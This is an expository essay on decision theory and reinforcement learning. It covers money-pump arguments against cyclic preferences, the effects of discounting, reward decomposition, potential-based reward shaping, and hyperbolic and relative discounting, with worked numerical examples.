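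This example has another problem under discounting. If each offer takes one step, the trader never collects the penalty, because the offers never end. An agent that accepts forever has $1 extra at the first step, $2 at the second and so on. Its discounted gain is 1/(1−γ)², or 100 at γ = 0.9, which is more than it would gain by stopping at any point. The trap works only if the trader can make infinitely many offers in a finite time.

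### The objection from planning

nostalgebraist argues that the usual money pump works only on an agent that can't plan. Going full circle costs $3 and the agent can't conjure the money back, but this is a fact about the world that a planner can take into account. The post isn't a defence of cyclic preferences, which nostalgebraist calls "kind of silly".

The objection succeeds against a pump made of three successive trades, and Gustafsson accepts that foresight blocks that version. It fails against the pump in which the payment comes first, because that pump exploits only agents that plan ahead. A greedy agent would refuse to pay, refuse to exchange A for the less preferred C, and then accept B, which it prefers to A. A planner pays because it foresees that it would otherwise accept C.

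A planner could escape by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and then keeping to that decision. But this fits badly with nostalgebraist's wish, stated in a comment, to exclude cases where the best move from a state depends on the path that led to it. At the third offer, the planner has A and can exchange it for B, which it prefers. If it refuses only because of its earlier decision, its choice depends on the past. The refusal would meet nostalgebraist's condition only if the state included that decision.

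One commenter gives a different reply, in which the agent doesn't know what offers will come. Suppose it has a voucher for A on a fixed future date, and someone offers to swap it for a voucher for B for a tiny fee. The agent prefers B to A by more than the fee, so the commenter thinks it must accept if its preferences are to guide its choices at all. Others could then offer C for B and A for C, and the agent would end up with its original voucher and less money. Discounting makes no difference, because the agent receives nothing until the fixed date.

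This shows how an agent with cyclic preferences could lose money in practice. It is weaker as an argument that the preferences are irrational, because the agent loses only because it doesn't know which offers come next. The same commenter adds that an agent with an orderly ranking can lose money similarly if it keeps expecting trades that never come. For that reason, Gustafsson lets the agent know every offer in advance.

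Another commenter imagines a diner with cyclic preferences among three pizzas. She orders A, and the waiter gives her a known number of chances to change her order for $1 each. The commenter expects her to refuse until the last chance and then change once. This prediction seems wrong if the waiter offers only the next pizza in the cycle. With two chances, she ends with B if she refuses the first and with C if she accepts it. If she prefers C to B by more than the extra dollar, she accepts both times. With three chances, she accepts all of them and eats A after paying $3, so this is an example of the pump with repeated offers.

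In a further version, the waiter rolls a die and allows a change only after a six, then rolls again. The diner gets whichever pizza she has chosen when a roll is not a six. Her chance of making three changes and returning to A is only 1 in 216. On the survival reading, the die works like a discount factor of 1/6. If her preferences have a strength of 4, this is below the threshold of 1/3, so she would rather accept every change than commit to keeping A.

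### Choosing when no plan is best

When γ is above 1/3, each of the four plans loses to another, which supports nostalgebraist's suspicion that an agent with cyclic preferences may be unable to plan. A commenter argues that the same problem arises without any sequence of trades, because someone with a preference cycle who has to name a favourite among A, B and C will want to change her answer as soon as she gives it.

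Levy (2014) reports in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that Gustafsson turned this complaint into an argument in 2013. The agent makes a single choice from A, B and C. Whichever option it takes, it prefers another, so its preferences can't support a stable choice. Because the argument needs no trader and no sequence of choices, foresight can't block it and discounting can't affect it.

Levy replies that preferences between pairs of options need not determine preferences among three. His example is Maurice, a character invented by the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, and staying at home to visiting Rome. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home seems cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. If all three options are open, he may happily choose Rome because it seems cultured rather than cowardly.

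One response is that Maurice's preferences aren't really cyclic, since staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering differs from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. Levy grants that we can't explain away every cycle this way, or no preferences would ever count as cyclic. But he thinks even someone with a true cycle may view an option differently when two others are available instead of one. If so, the date-by-date verdicts above 1/3 don't show that the agent will be dissatisfied with every plan. They do mean that it can no longer choose a plan using only its preferences between pairs of states, so it needs a further rule.

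The Uncovered-Choice Rule, from tournament theory, is one candidate. It forbids an option X if some other option beats both X and everything that X beats. In a choice among A, B, C and A−, A beats A− and also beats C, the only option that A− beats. The rule therefore forbids A− and allows A, B and C.

Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, uses this rule to show how far one can defend cyclic preferences. Chrisoula Andreou holds that cyclic preferences can be rational, but that an agent also needs to classify options as good, poor and so on to avoid being money-pumped. Thoma replies that preferences alone are enough if the agent applies the Uncovered-Choice Rule to the whole series of choices. The agent must then sometimes refuse a trade it would prefer to accept. She notes that the rule can also require an agent making a single choice among many options to choose one even though it prefers another.

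The result depends on which rule the agent adopts. Thomas Schwartz proposed a more permissive rule, which allows every member of a cycle unless something outside the cycle beats one of them. This rule allows A−, the outcome of the money pump, because A− is part of a larger cycle in which B beats A−, C beats B, and A− beats C.

The Uncovered-Choice Rule is also less reliable if the agent cares about the states along the way. In the four-plan example, it forbids the full circle only when γ is above 0.382. When γ is between 1/3 and 0.382, staying in A beats only stopping at C, and the full circle beats both. The rule then allows the full circle and forbids staying.

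Lowering the cost per trade widens this range. For strength g and small cost c, the upper end is about 1 − √(3c/g). At one cent per trade and a strength of 4, the rule forbids staying and allows the full circle for every γ between about 0.498 and 0.917. The agent then pays three cents to visit B and then C, and discounting makes the trip look worthwhile because B comes first. This doesn't refute Thoma's defence, which concerns final outcomes, but the defence can be extended to states along the way only if discounting is fairly weak.

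### Reasonable cycles and resolute agents

The case for cyclic preferences rests partly on examples in which they look sensible. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, compares three flats with the same rent:

| Flat | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | Garden | 5 minutes |
| B | 70 m² | Skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| C | 100 m² | Brick wall | 30 minutes |

Someone choosing between flats A, B and C might prefer B to A for its size and view, C to B for its size and commute, and A to C for its view and commute. In each comparison, she prefers the flat that is better in two of the three respects.

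Thoma also discusses the self-torturer, an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A device gives its wearer electric shocks at one of 1,000 settings. He can go up one setting a week, and receives $10,000 each time. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the higher of the two. But the top setting is so painful that he would give up all the money to return to the bottom.

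Reaching the top setting takes 999 weeks, or about 19 years. If the wearer's discount factor is 0.99 per week, the time he spends at the top has about 0.004% of the total weight. A wearer who discounts this heavily could approve the whole climb in advance despite knowing how it ends, much as the agent with γ below 1/3 approves the full circle. A wearer who discounts very little gives nearly all the weight to the top setting, so he needs a reason to stop on the way up even though he prefers each setting to the one before it.

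In her thesis, Thoma argues that money pumps can't show what is wrong with such preferences if preferences between complete outcomes are the only standard. Adding A− to the options produces a larger cycle, and nothing identifies A− as the mistake. The Uncovered-Choice Rule in her later paper rules out A− using only preferences. But in both works she thinks that simpler attitudes, such as wanting more money or less pain, better explain what the agent has lost. In the thesis, she concludes that instrumental rationality requires acyclic preferences only of agents who want stable dispositions to choose.

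The remaining difficulty is how an agent can carry out a plan to keep A. Even an agent that uses the Uncovered-Choice Rule will end with A− after three trades if it applies the rule afresh to the options still open at each offer. Once it has C and can no longer return to A for free, the rule permits A−. To avoid this, the agent has to be resolute, which means following its earlier plan even where it would now choose differently without one.

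Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of resolute choice and rejects each as a defence of cyclic preferences. On the simplest, the agent acts against its present preference, which he considers irrational because that preference already takes into account everything the agent cares about. On another, adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences, so it avoids the money pump only by giving up its cyclic preferences, which is consistent with the argument's conclusion that it should give them up. On a third, the agent becomes unable to abandon its plan, but the original problem didn't include a way for it to bind itself.

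On a more promising account, the agent cares about keeping to its plan or about not being pumped. "A− when I could have kept A" is then a different outcome from A−, and the agent may prefer C to it. Gustafsson answers that this treats a sunk cost as a reason. When the agent has C and the trader offers A−, the agent has already lost the chance to keep A for free. If it prefers A− to C, he sees no reason for it to care about what it could have had earlier.

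The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposes a rule called self-regulation, which requires an agent to avoid, if possible, any move that could lead, through permitted later choices, to a result it would reject in a direct choice among all the available plans. An agent following this rule would therefore refuse to pay for A at the start. Gustafsson replies that his own proof by contradiction still shows that refusing is irrational. He also constructs a pump with gambles in which every available move leads to a result the agent would have rejected, so self-regulation no longer forbids paying.

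The dispute is over whether to judge the rationality of a whole series of choices or of each choice given what is still possible. An agent with state utilities and a constant discount factor never has to decide between these standards, because the plan it ranks best at the start remains best at every later step. A cyclic agent does have to decide. At the third offer of the redesigned pump, it can take B because it prefers B to A, or keep A because refusing every offer was the only plan that would have saved it from paying. Gustafsson's argument requires it to take B, while Thoma's defence allows it to keep A.

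## Rewards for moving between states

In the money pumps so far, the agent cares about what it holds. One commenter on *a confusion about preference orderings* describes an agent that cares only about its moves between states. Each move has a value, which may be negative, and the agent plans the series of moves with the largest total value. The commenter objects that nostalgebraist is wrong to call C this agent's favourite state, since the agent has no preferences between states.

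This reading departs from the post, which stipulates that only states can be better or worse. But it is a natural reading of money-pump stories, because each move in them has a price. How discounting affects an agent that values moves depends on where those values come from.

### Moves worth the rise in a state function

Suppose a function Φ gives each state a number, and a move from s to s′ is worth Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Staying put is worth nothing. An agent that starts in s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂ and so on collects

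(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Every level after the first appears twice. Φ(s₁) has weight 1 in the first bracket and −γ in the second, which leaves 1−γ. Φ(s₂) has weight γ and then −γ², which leaves γ(1−γ). The sum is therefore

−Φ(s₀) + (1−γ)·[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The square bracket is the ordinary discounted sum with Φ as the state utility. Since all the plans share the same starting state and 1−γ is positive, this agent ranks endless plans exactly as an agent that values the states does. This requires only that Φ be bounded, or at least grow slowly enough for the sums to converge.

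In the detour, with levels of 6 for A, 0 for B and 10 for C, the agent loses 6 on the first move and gains 10 on the second. The trip is worth −6 + 10γ, which is positive when γ is above 0.6. An agent that values the states has the same threshold. An agent that values rises in level gets nothing from remaining in C, but it stays because every move out of C is a loss.

The rises around any loop add up to zero without discounting, but usually not with it. An agent that goes from B to C to A and back to B collects 10, −4 and −6, which is worth about 1.5 at γ = 0.9 because the gain comes first. Repeating the loop forever is worth about 5.7, which is less than the 10 the agent gets by going to C and staying there. To find out whether an agent likes circling for its own sake, one has to add up the values around the loop without discounting.

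The equivalence also fails for finite plans. The last level has no later move to offset it, so it keeps its full weight, as if the final state lasted forever. Suppose the agent has only two steps, and can either spend them in A or go to B and then C. An agent that values rises goes when γ is above 0.6. An agent that values states compares 10γ for going with 6 + 6γ for staying, so it never goes. Without discounting, the rises in a finite plan add up to the last level minus the first, so an agent that values rises judges the plan by its final state alone.

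### Moves worth something in themselves

Now suppose the agent can go from A to B to C and back to A, and each of these moves is worth g and costs c. Staying put is still worth nothing. Circling forever is worth

(g − c) + γ(g − c) + γ²(g − c) + … = (g − c)/(1−γ)

If g exceeds c, this is positive at every γ, and stopping at any point only loses the value of the later moves. With g = 4 and c = 1, circling is worth 30 at γ = 0.9 and 3.75 at γ = 0.2, so the agent circles in both cases. In the four-plan money pump, however, the agent approved of the full circle only if it discounted strongly.

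No state function can produce these values, because they add up to 3g around the loop, while the changes in a state function would add up to zero. The agent still has no preference cycle among its plans, since each plan has a single total. It is buying something it likes, as a passenger does when paying for a carousel ride that ends where it began. Another commenter makes a similar point, that an agent may prefer to be money-pumped and see no problem with it.

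The commenter who proposed this reading thinks that money-pump arguments are meant to rule out such agents, leaving only agents whose total depends on the state they reach. A money pump doesn't seem able to do this, because on each round the agent pays 3 for moves it values at 12. Calling that a loss already assumes that only the states matter.

The result doesn't depend on γ because of two assumptions. One is that a payment lowers the agent's reward only at the step when the agent makes it. In the four-plan example, each dollar counted at every step the agent had it, so losing one lowered the reward at every step from then on. If dollars counted that way here, a payment of c would lower the total discounted reward by c/(1−γ), and a move would be worth paying for only if γ were below 1 − c/g, which is 0.75 with the present numbers.

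The other assumption is that every move is worth its price. Suppose instead that, after the fee, the first two moves are worth 3 each and the move from C back to A is worth −5. A full round still gains 1 without discounting, but an agent in C has to take the loss first. It goes round again only if 3γ + 3γ² exceeds 5, so an agent with γ above about 0.884 circles forever and a less patient one stops at C.

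### Splitting a pattern of arrows

Most patterns of arrows combine the two cases. Suppose moving from A to B is worth 1, from B to C is worth 7, and from C to A is worth 1. The loop totals 9, an average of 3 per move. Subtracting 3 from each move leaves −2, 4 and −2. These add up to zero, so they are the changes in a state function that assigns 2 to A, 0 to B and 4 to C.

| Move | Value | Rise in Φ | Cyclic remainder |
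|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| B to C | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| C to A | 1 | −2 | 3 |

These values combine the ranking from the detour, in which C is best and B is worst, with a reward of 3 for every move forward. Together they look like a plain preference cycle, in which each state is better than the one before.

Combinatorial Hodge theory extends this to any finite network of states. It splits the value of each move into the change in a function of the state and a remainder. The remainders on moves into any state add up to the same total as those on moves out of it. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to the Helmholtz decomposition in physics, which splits a vector field into the gradient of a potential and a part with no sources or sinks.

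Discounted sums add, so the state and cyclic parts of a plan's value can be calculated separately. For an agent starting in A, the state part is between −2 and 2, whatever the plan and γ. The cyclic part of circling forever is worth 3/(1−γ), which is 30 at γ = 0.9 and 300 at γ = 0.99. As discounting weakens, the preference for circling therefore comes to outweigh any preference between states.

A fee on each move reduces the cyclic part but doesn't change the state part. The table shows when an agent that has reached C goes around the cycle again instead of staying there.

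| Fee per move | The agent leaves C if |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | γ has any value |
| 2 | γ is above 0.56 |
| 2.9 | γ is above 0.95 |
| 3 or more | never |

A fee of exactly 3 cancels the remainder, so the agent behaves like one with state utilities of 2, 0 and 4 for A, B and C. If γ is above 0.5, it goes from A through B to C and stays there.

Jenner and colleagues prove a discounted version of the split, but its parts differ from those of the undiscounted one. Their state-derived part consists of terms of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ multiplies the new level. Over an endless plan, each level after the first now cancels completely. For example, Φ(s₁) has weight γ from the first move and −γ from the second. The sum is −Φ(s₀) for every plan, so this part doesn't affect what the agent chooses.

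If all moves are weighted equally, the remainder's values on the moves out of each state add up to γ times the sum of its values on the moves into that state. The remainder is an ordinary circulation only when γ is 1.

If an agent gets a reward of 3 for every move around the loop and cannot stay put, the discounted remainder is zero, because a constant Φ of −3/(1−γ) gives γΦ − Φ = 3 on every move. The reward cannot influence this agent's choices because it has none. If the agent can also stay put for a reward of 0, the state-derived part is 1.5 for every action, and the remainder is 1.5 for moving and −1.5 for staying. The remainder preserves the difference of 3 between moving and staying, which the agent's choice depends on.

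Preferences between states also end up influencing the discounted remainder. An ordinary rise can be written as

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1−γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets can't affect any choice. The last term gives the agent a reward of (1−γ)Φ for each state it enters, which restates the earlier identity. The undiscounted split therefore separates preferences between states from a preference for going in circles, while the discounted split removes a part of the reward that doesn't affect choice.

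Jenner and colleagues use the discounted split to compare reward functions. Two reward functions that differ only by a term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) have the same remainder. No reward function that differs from them by such a term has a smaller sum of squares than this remainder.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Engineers who train agents by reinforcement learning often add bonus rewards, called reward shaping, to guide an agent that would otherwise rarely reach its goal. A badly chosen bonus can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding γΦ(next) − Φ(current) to the reward for each move never changes which policy is best, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state.

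This is because, after the cancellation above, the bonus lowers the value of every policy in a state s by Φ(s), so the differences between policies stay the same. Policies that were nearly the best therefore remain nearly the best, as Klassen (2016) notes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward can make an inferior policy look best. In their proof, the agent can jump from any state to any other, which is rarely realistic. Jenner and colleagues reach the same conclusion when the designer knows that some moves are impossible, provided that the agent might be able to control which of the possible next states it enters. For instance, a designer may know that a robot on a grid cannot teleport, but not where the walls are.

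Although Φ doesn't change the best policy, it can make that policy much easier to find. Klassen points out that learning would be easy if Φ(s) were the highest value the agent can achieve from s. In the detour, with γ = 0.9, those values are 90 for A and 100 for both B and C. With the bonus, the immediate reward is 6 + 0.9·90 − 90 = −3 for staying in A and 0 + 0.9·100 − 90 = 0 for going to B, so even a greedy agent goes to B.

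The bonus effectively reverses the arrow between A and B, which is the option nostalgebraist rejected. The new arrow leads to the right choice, but its direction depends on γ. At γ = 0.5, the values become 12, 20 and 20, and the same calculation gives 0 for staying and −2 for going to B.

An observer who knows only which policies are best can't tell the original rewards from the shaped ones. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues such ambiguities, which limit what anyone can infer about rewards from data such as behaviour.

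Using the true values as Φ requires solving the problem first, so designers use estimates. Klassen describes a grid where every step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction at least 80% of the time. The estimate for each state is the negative of its distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that an agent with such a bonus learns exactly like an agent that has no bonus but starts with Φ added to its estimate of each move's value. The bonus therefore acts as a first guess that experience can correct.

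A term of this form, with its sign reversed, also appears in a discussion under the LessWrong post *Coherence of Caches and Agents* about whether rewards for single steps can reproduce any chosen values for the states. They can, if the reward for each move is the value of the current state minus the discounted value of the next one. But then every plan from a given state has the same total, so the rewards give the agent no reason to choose one policy over another.

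### Bonuses that change the best policy

A designer can easily leave out the γ and give a bonus of Φ(next) − Φ(current). Suppose an agent must choose once between X, which gives a reward of 1 at every step, and Y, which gives 0. Both last forever, so X is better at every γ. The designer mistakenly thinks Y is promising and gives it a Φ 20 higher than X's.

Choosing Y now brings a one-time bonus of 20, while the rewards in X have a discounted value of 1/(1−γ). Y looks better whenever γ is below 0.95. At γ = 0.9, the agent gives up rewards worth 10 because of a bonus meant only to guide it.

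The correct bonus avoids this by later deducting the reward it gave. Let Φ be 20 for Y and 0 for both X and the starting state. At γ = 0.9, entering Y adds 18 to the agent's reward, and each further step in Y subtracts 2, because 0.9·20 − 20 = −2. The discounted deductions add up to 18. Leaving out γ removes these deductions, which affects the agent's choice in the same way as adding a reward of 20(1−γ) for every step in Y. This extra reward is 2 per step at γ = 0.9 but only 0.2 at γ = 0.99, so the error matters less as γ approaches 1.

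A bonus that rewards circling has the opposite relation to γ. Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 paper, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, described an agent learning to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, which Klassen quotes, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

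Klassen gives a simplified version with four positions in a row before the goal. Every move between neighbouring positions has a reward of −1, and the final move to the goal has a reward of 100. The designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip between two positions gains 1, and without discounting the agent can collect unlimited reward without reaching the goal. If the designer instead adds the change in Φ, with Φ set to 0, 3, 6 and 9 at the four positions, each step back also loses 3. A round trip then gives −2, the same as under the original rewards.

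Klassen's example has no discounting. With a discount factor γ, the faulty bonus does harm only if γ is above about 0.995. An agent next to the goal then gains by stepping back and returning before it enters the goal, because −1 + 2γ + 100γ² exceeds 100. With a lower γ, the agent takes the 100 at once.

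## Discount schedules that produce reversals and cycles

An agent with a constant discount factor γ keeps to its plan unless it learns something new, because each passing step raises the weight of every remaining step by the same factor, 1/γ. Economists call this time consistency. It requires γ to be the same at every distance into the future, for everything the agent cares about, and over intervals of every length.

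### Rates that fall with distance

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 6 or wait one more step for a reward of 10. It weights each reward by 1/(1+t), where t is the delay and a reward in the next state has a delay of 0. When the 6 has a delay of 1 and the 10 has a delay of 2, the 6 is worth 3 and the 10 is worth 3.33, so the agent plans to wait for the 10. One step later, the 6 is worth 6 and the 10 is worth 5, so the agent takes the 6.

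With a constant γ above 0.6, the agent prefers the 10 however far off the two rewards are. Under the schedule 1/(1+t), the first step of delay multiplies the weight by 1/2, the next by 2/3, the next by 3/4 and so on. The agent therefore takes the 6 when it is available immediately, because 10 × 1/2 is less than 6, but prefers the 10 when the 6 is at least one step away, because the extra step then multiplies the weight by 2/3 or more.

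Economists call schedules like this hyperbolic. Manzini and Mariotti's *Choice Over Time* (2007) gives the general form (1+*at*)^(−*b*/*a*), which approaches constant discounting at rate *b* as *a* shrinks to zero.

The economist Robert Strotz analysed such changes of plan in 1955. Callender writes in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* that people widely report his theorem as proof that an agent is time-consistent if and only if it discounts at a constant rate. This leaves out a condition, because a discount rate that varies over time does not by itself make an agent inconsistent, as Rasmusen points out in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*. If the weights belong to fixed dates, say 1/2 for Tuesday and 1/3 for Wednesday, then on Tuesday the agent still compares 6/2 with 10/3 and waits. The agent reverses its choice only if it restarts the schedule every day,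 so that the current day always has weight 1.

An agent that doesn't know its own γ can also arrive at the schedule 1/(1+t). If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average of γᵗ is exactly 1/(1+t). Chambers, Echenique and Miller (2021), in *Decreasing Impatience*, credit a 1998 paper by Sozou with deriving falling rates from this kind of uncertainty. But if γ is the chance of surviving each step, the agent should not restart the schedule after each step. Surviving one step is evidence for a higher γ and raises the chance of surviving the next from 1/2 to 2/3. The 10 is then worth 6.67, so the agent waits for it as planned.

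### Naive and sophisticated agents

A simpler schedule, called quasi-hyperbolic, gives an immediate reward a weight of 1 and a reward delayed by t steps a weight of βγᵗ, where β is below 1. The first step of delay multiplies the weight by βγ, and each later step multiplies it by γ alone.

Suppose the states in the detour have utilities of 6 for A, 0 for B and 10 for C, and the agent can stay in C forever. Leaving A now and leaving one step later lead to different states only at the first two steps. Waiting gives 6 immediately and 0 at the second step, while leaving now gives 0 immediately and 10 at the second step. The agent therefore prefers to wait if 10βγ is below 6, which is true for every γ when β = 0.5.

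Whether such an agent ever leaves A depends on how it expects to act later. A naive agent assumes that it will follow the plan it now prefers. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, it plans to leave A at the next step, but when that step comes it makes the same plan again, so it stays in A forever. It would still stay if γ were 0.999, so the weak discounting that nostalgebraist assumes is not enough to get this agent to C.

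A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and plans around them. Ok and Masatlioglu (2003), in *A General Theory of Time Preferences*, model this as a game in which the agent at each date is a separate player, who can stop or pass the decision to the next player. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, leaving A now is worth 12 more than never leaving, compared with 13.5 more for leaving one step later, 12.15 for two steps and 10.9 for three. The agent is willing to wait if it expects to leave within two steps, but it prefers leaving now to waiting three. A sophisticated agent therefore leaves after at most two steps.

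Foresight is less useful at γ = 0.7, where leaving now is worse than never leaving by 1.33, but planning to leave at the next step is still better than staying by 1.17. A sophisticated agent stays in A and knows that it will, but it would give up some reward for a way to bind itself. In the choice between 6 and 10, an agent with the schedule 1/(1+t) would also agree in advance to any binding offer above 9 in place of the 10. Rasmusen counts such behaviour as evidence for hyperbolic discounting when no other explanation fits, and gives the example of a saver who joins a bank plan that penalises her for stopping.

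Foresight sometimes makes no difference to behaviour. For example, an agent has $33 to spend over three steps, with logarithmic utility and weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Its best plan is to spend $18, then $9, then $6. At the second step the weights restart at 1 and 1/2, so the agent divides its remaining $15 into $10 and $5. It spends the same amounts even if it foresees this change. *Four days later in Cincinnati* (2012) describes the general pattern, in which an agent starts with a plan that favours early consumption and then brings even more of it forward.

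A sophisticated agent foresees the $10 and the $5 but still spends $18 first, because with logarithmic utility, how much it should leave doesn't depend on how its later self divides the remainder. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* credits the economist Robert Pollak with observing in 1968 that naive and sophisticated plans always agree when utility is logarithmic. With other utility functions, they generally differ.

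### Several discount factors in one agent

An agent can also become inconsistent by discounting different kinds of reward at different constant rates. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that can work or play at each step. Play gives a reward of 0.5, discounted at γ = 0.5, and work gives a reward of 0.3, discounted at γ = 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the two discounted sums.

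| Plan | From play | From work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

At the current step, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. Seen from now, play at the next step is worth 0.25 and work 0.27, and after that play falls further behind. The best plan is therefore to play once and then work forever. But when the next step comes, play is again worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so the agent plays again. If it chooses afresh at every step, it plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table. Predicting this doesn't help the agent, because playing now is worth more than working now and leaves all the later options unchanged.

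Each objective is time-consistent on its own. Adding them creates the inconsistency, because today the agent gives tomorrow's play a weight of 0.5 and tomorrow's work a weight of 0.9, but tomorrow it will give both a weight of 1.

Pitis proves that no fixed way of combining such objectives avoids this. He assumes that each objective satisfies the axioms of expected utility and is dynamically consistent. He requires the combined preference to do the same, and to be indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. By a theorem of John Harsanyi, the combined value must then be a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, with the same weights everywhere. Before a step, the agent ranks plans for what comes after it by w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂, but after the step it ranks the same plans by w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. If the objectives can conflict at all, the two rankings are guaranteed to agree only if γ₁ equals γ₂.

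His remedy is to let the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. In the example, the weights after one step are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Play is then worth 0.25 and work 0.27, so the agent works, as planned. After ten steps, the weight of play is about 0.3% of the weight of work. The agent has to remember one extra number for each objective. Once the state includes these numbers, an ordinary policy can implement the plan to play once and then work.

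The drawback is that the agent's preferences at the first step then decide everything it does later. Pitis considers this a strong argument against relying on consistency to fix a long-run policy, since preferences change and later generations shouldn't have to carry out the wishes of earlier ones. He proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which the agent gives a share η to the updated weights and the rest to the weights it would choose afresh.

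To test it, he lets the agent's taste shift over ten steps from playing constantly to playing once every ten steps. With η = 1, the agent plays once and works forever, which is worth 3.2 by its original standard. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step, which is worth 3.105. With η = 0, it plays for the first five steps and gets 2.635. The agent can thus adopt its new taste and lose little by its original standard.

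Several discount factors can also produce falling rates when there is only one thing to discount. If two people discount the same rewards at 0.5 and 0.9, and a planner averages their weights, the planner's weights are 1, 0.7, 0.53, 0.427 and so on. The factor from one step to the next rises from 0.7 to 0.757 to 0.806 and approaches 0.9, because the patient person has most of the remaining weight at long delays. Chambers and colleagues cite two earlier papers, by Zuber and by Jackson and Yariv, which show that such averaging is incompatible with time consistency. They also show that when every participant in a market discounts at a constant rate, prices can follow any schedule in which impatience falls with delay.

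### Discounting that depends on the interval

The agents so far give every date a single weight at any one moment, so they can always rank dated rewards from best to worst. This fails if the discount factor between two dates depends on the length of the gap and the factor for a long gap isn't the product of the factors for the shorter gaps that make it up. Suppose an agent uses a factor of 0.7 for a gap of one step and 0.6 for a gap of two. It can have a reward with utility 55 now, 71 after one step or 100 after two.

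| Choice | Later reward, discounted to the earlier date | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 55 now or 71 after one step | 0.7 × 71 = 49.7 | 55 now |
| 71 after one step or 100 after two | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 71 after one step |
| 55 now or 100 after two steps | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 100 after two steps |

This is a preference cycle at a single moment, even though every reward has a fixed utility. The agent's discount factor for one step is 0.7, which compounds to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 over two steps, but the agent uses 0.6 when it directly compares rewards two steps apart. Any two-step factor other than 0.49 produces a cycle for some set of rewards.

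If the two-step factor is below 0.49, the cycle runs the other way. Ok and Masatlioglu give an example of this in which someone prefers $100 today to $250 in two weeks, $250 in two weeks to $200 next week, and $200 next week to $100 today. She will wait one more week for an extra $50, but she won't wait two weeks for an extra $150.

Their theory, called relative discounting, covers both cases. The agent has a utility u for each reward and a factor D(t, s) that converts utility at date s into utility at date t. It prefers x at date t to y at date s if

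u(x) > D(t, s) · u(y)

Converting back inverts the factor, so D(s, t) = 1/D(t, s). The preferences contain no cycles if and only if D(t, r) = D(t, s) · D(s, r) for any three dates. If the factors also depend only on the length of the gap, the theory reduces to discounting with a constant γ.

Preference reversals and cycles can therefore occur separately. Under a hyperbolic schedule, the discount factors for consecutive gaps multiply to give the factor for the whole gap, so the agent never has a cycle at one moment. But each factor also depends on how far away the gap is, so an agent that restarts the schedule at each step reverses some of its choices as the rewards draw nearer. If the factor instead depends only on the length of the gap, and is 0.7 for one step and 0.6 for two, the agent's preference between two given rewards stays the same as they draw nearer. This agent has cycles because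 the factors for two one-step gaps multiply to 0.49, not 0.6.

Ok and Masatlioglu allow cycles only if they involve at least three dates. They regard a cycle among rewards at only two dates as a mistake in combining time and money, which the passage of time can't justify. Their theory covers only single rewards at single dates. It doesn't rank whole sequences of states, so it can't determine whether to take the detour.

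An agent with such a cycle can still make a choice if the rewards arrive in order and it must take or refuse each one. At step one, it would take the 71, because the 100 is then worth 70. A sophisticated agent foresees this, so it compares 55 now with 71 after one step and takes the 55. A naive agent refuses the 55 because it plans to wait for the 100, then takes the 71 a step later, which it originally liked less than the 55. Ok and Masatlioglu prove that a consistent choice like the sophisticated agent's exists under fairly mild conditions, and that if there are several, the agent is indifferent between them at the start.

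### What people do

The best-known evidence against constant discounting is that most people prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in a year and a day to $100 in a year. In 1981, the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money at various later dates would be as good to them as a given amount now. Manzini and Mariotti report that the answers implied an annual discount rate of 345% over one month and 19% over ten years.

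Thaler's figures fit hyperbolic discounting, but they could also reflect the length of the interval, because in his questions a longer delay is also a longer interval. Suppose an agent applies a factor of 0.7 to any single step, whenever it starts, and 0.6 to two steps together. Its average factor per step rises from 0.7 over one step to about 0.775 over two, so it seems to become more patient with distance even though it discounts every single step equally. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to keep the length of the interval fixed and move it further into the future.

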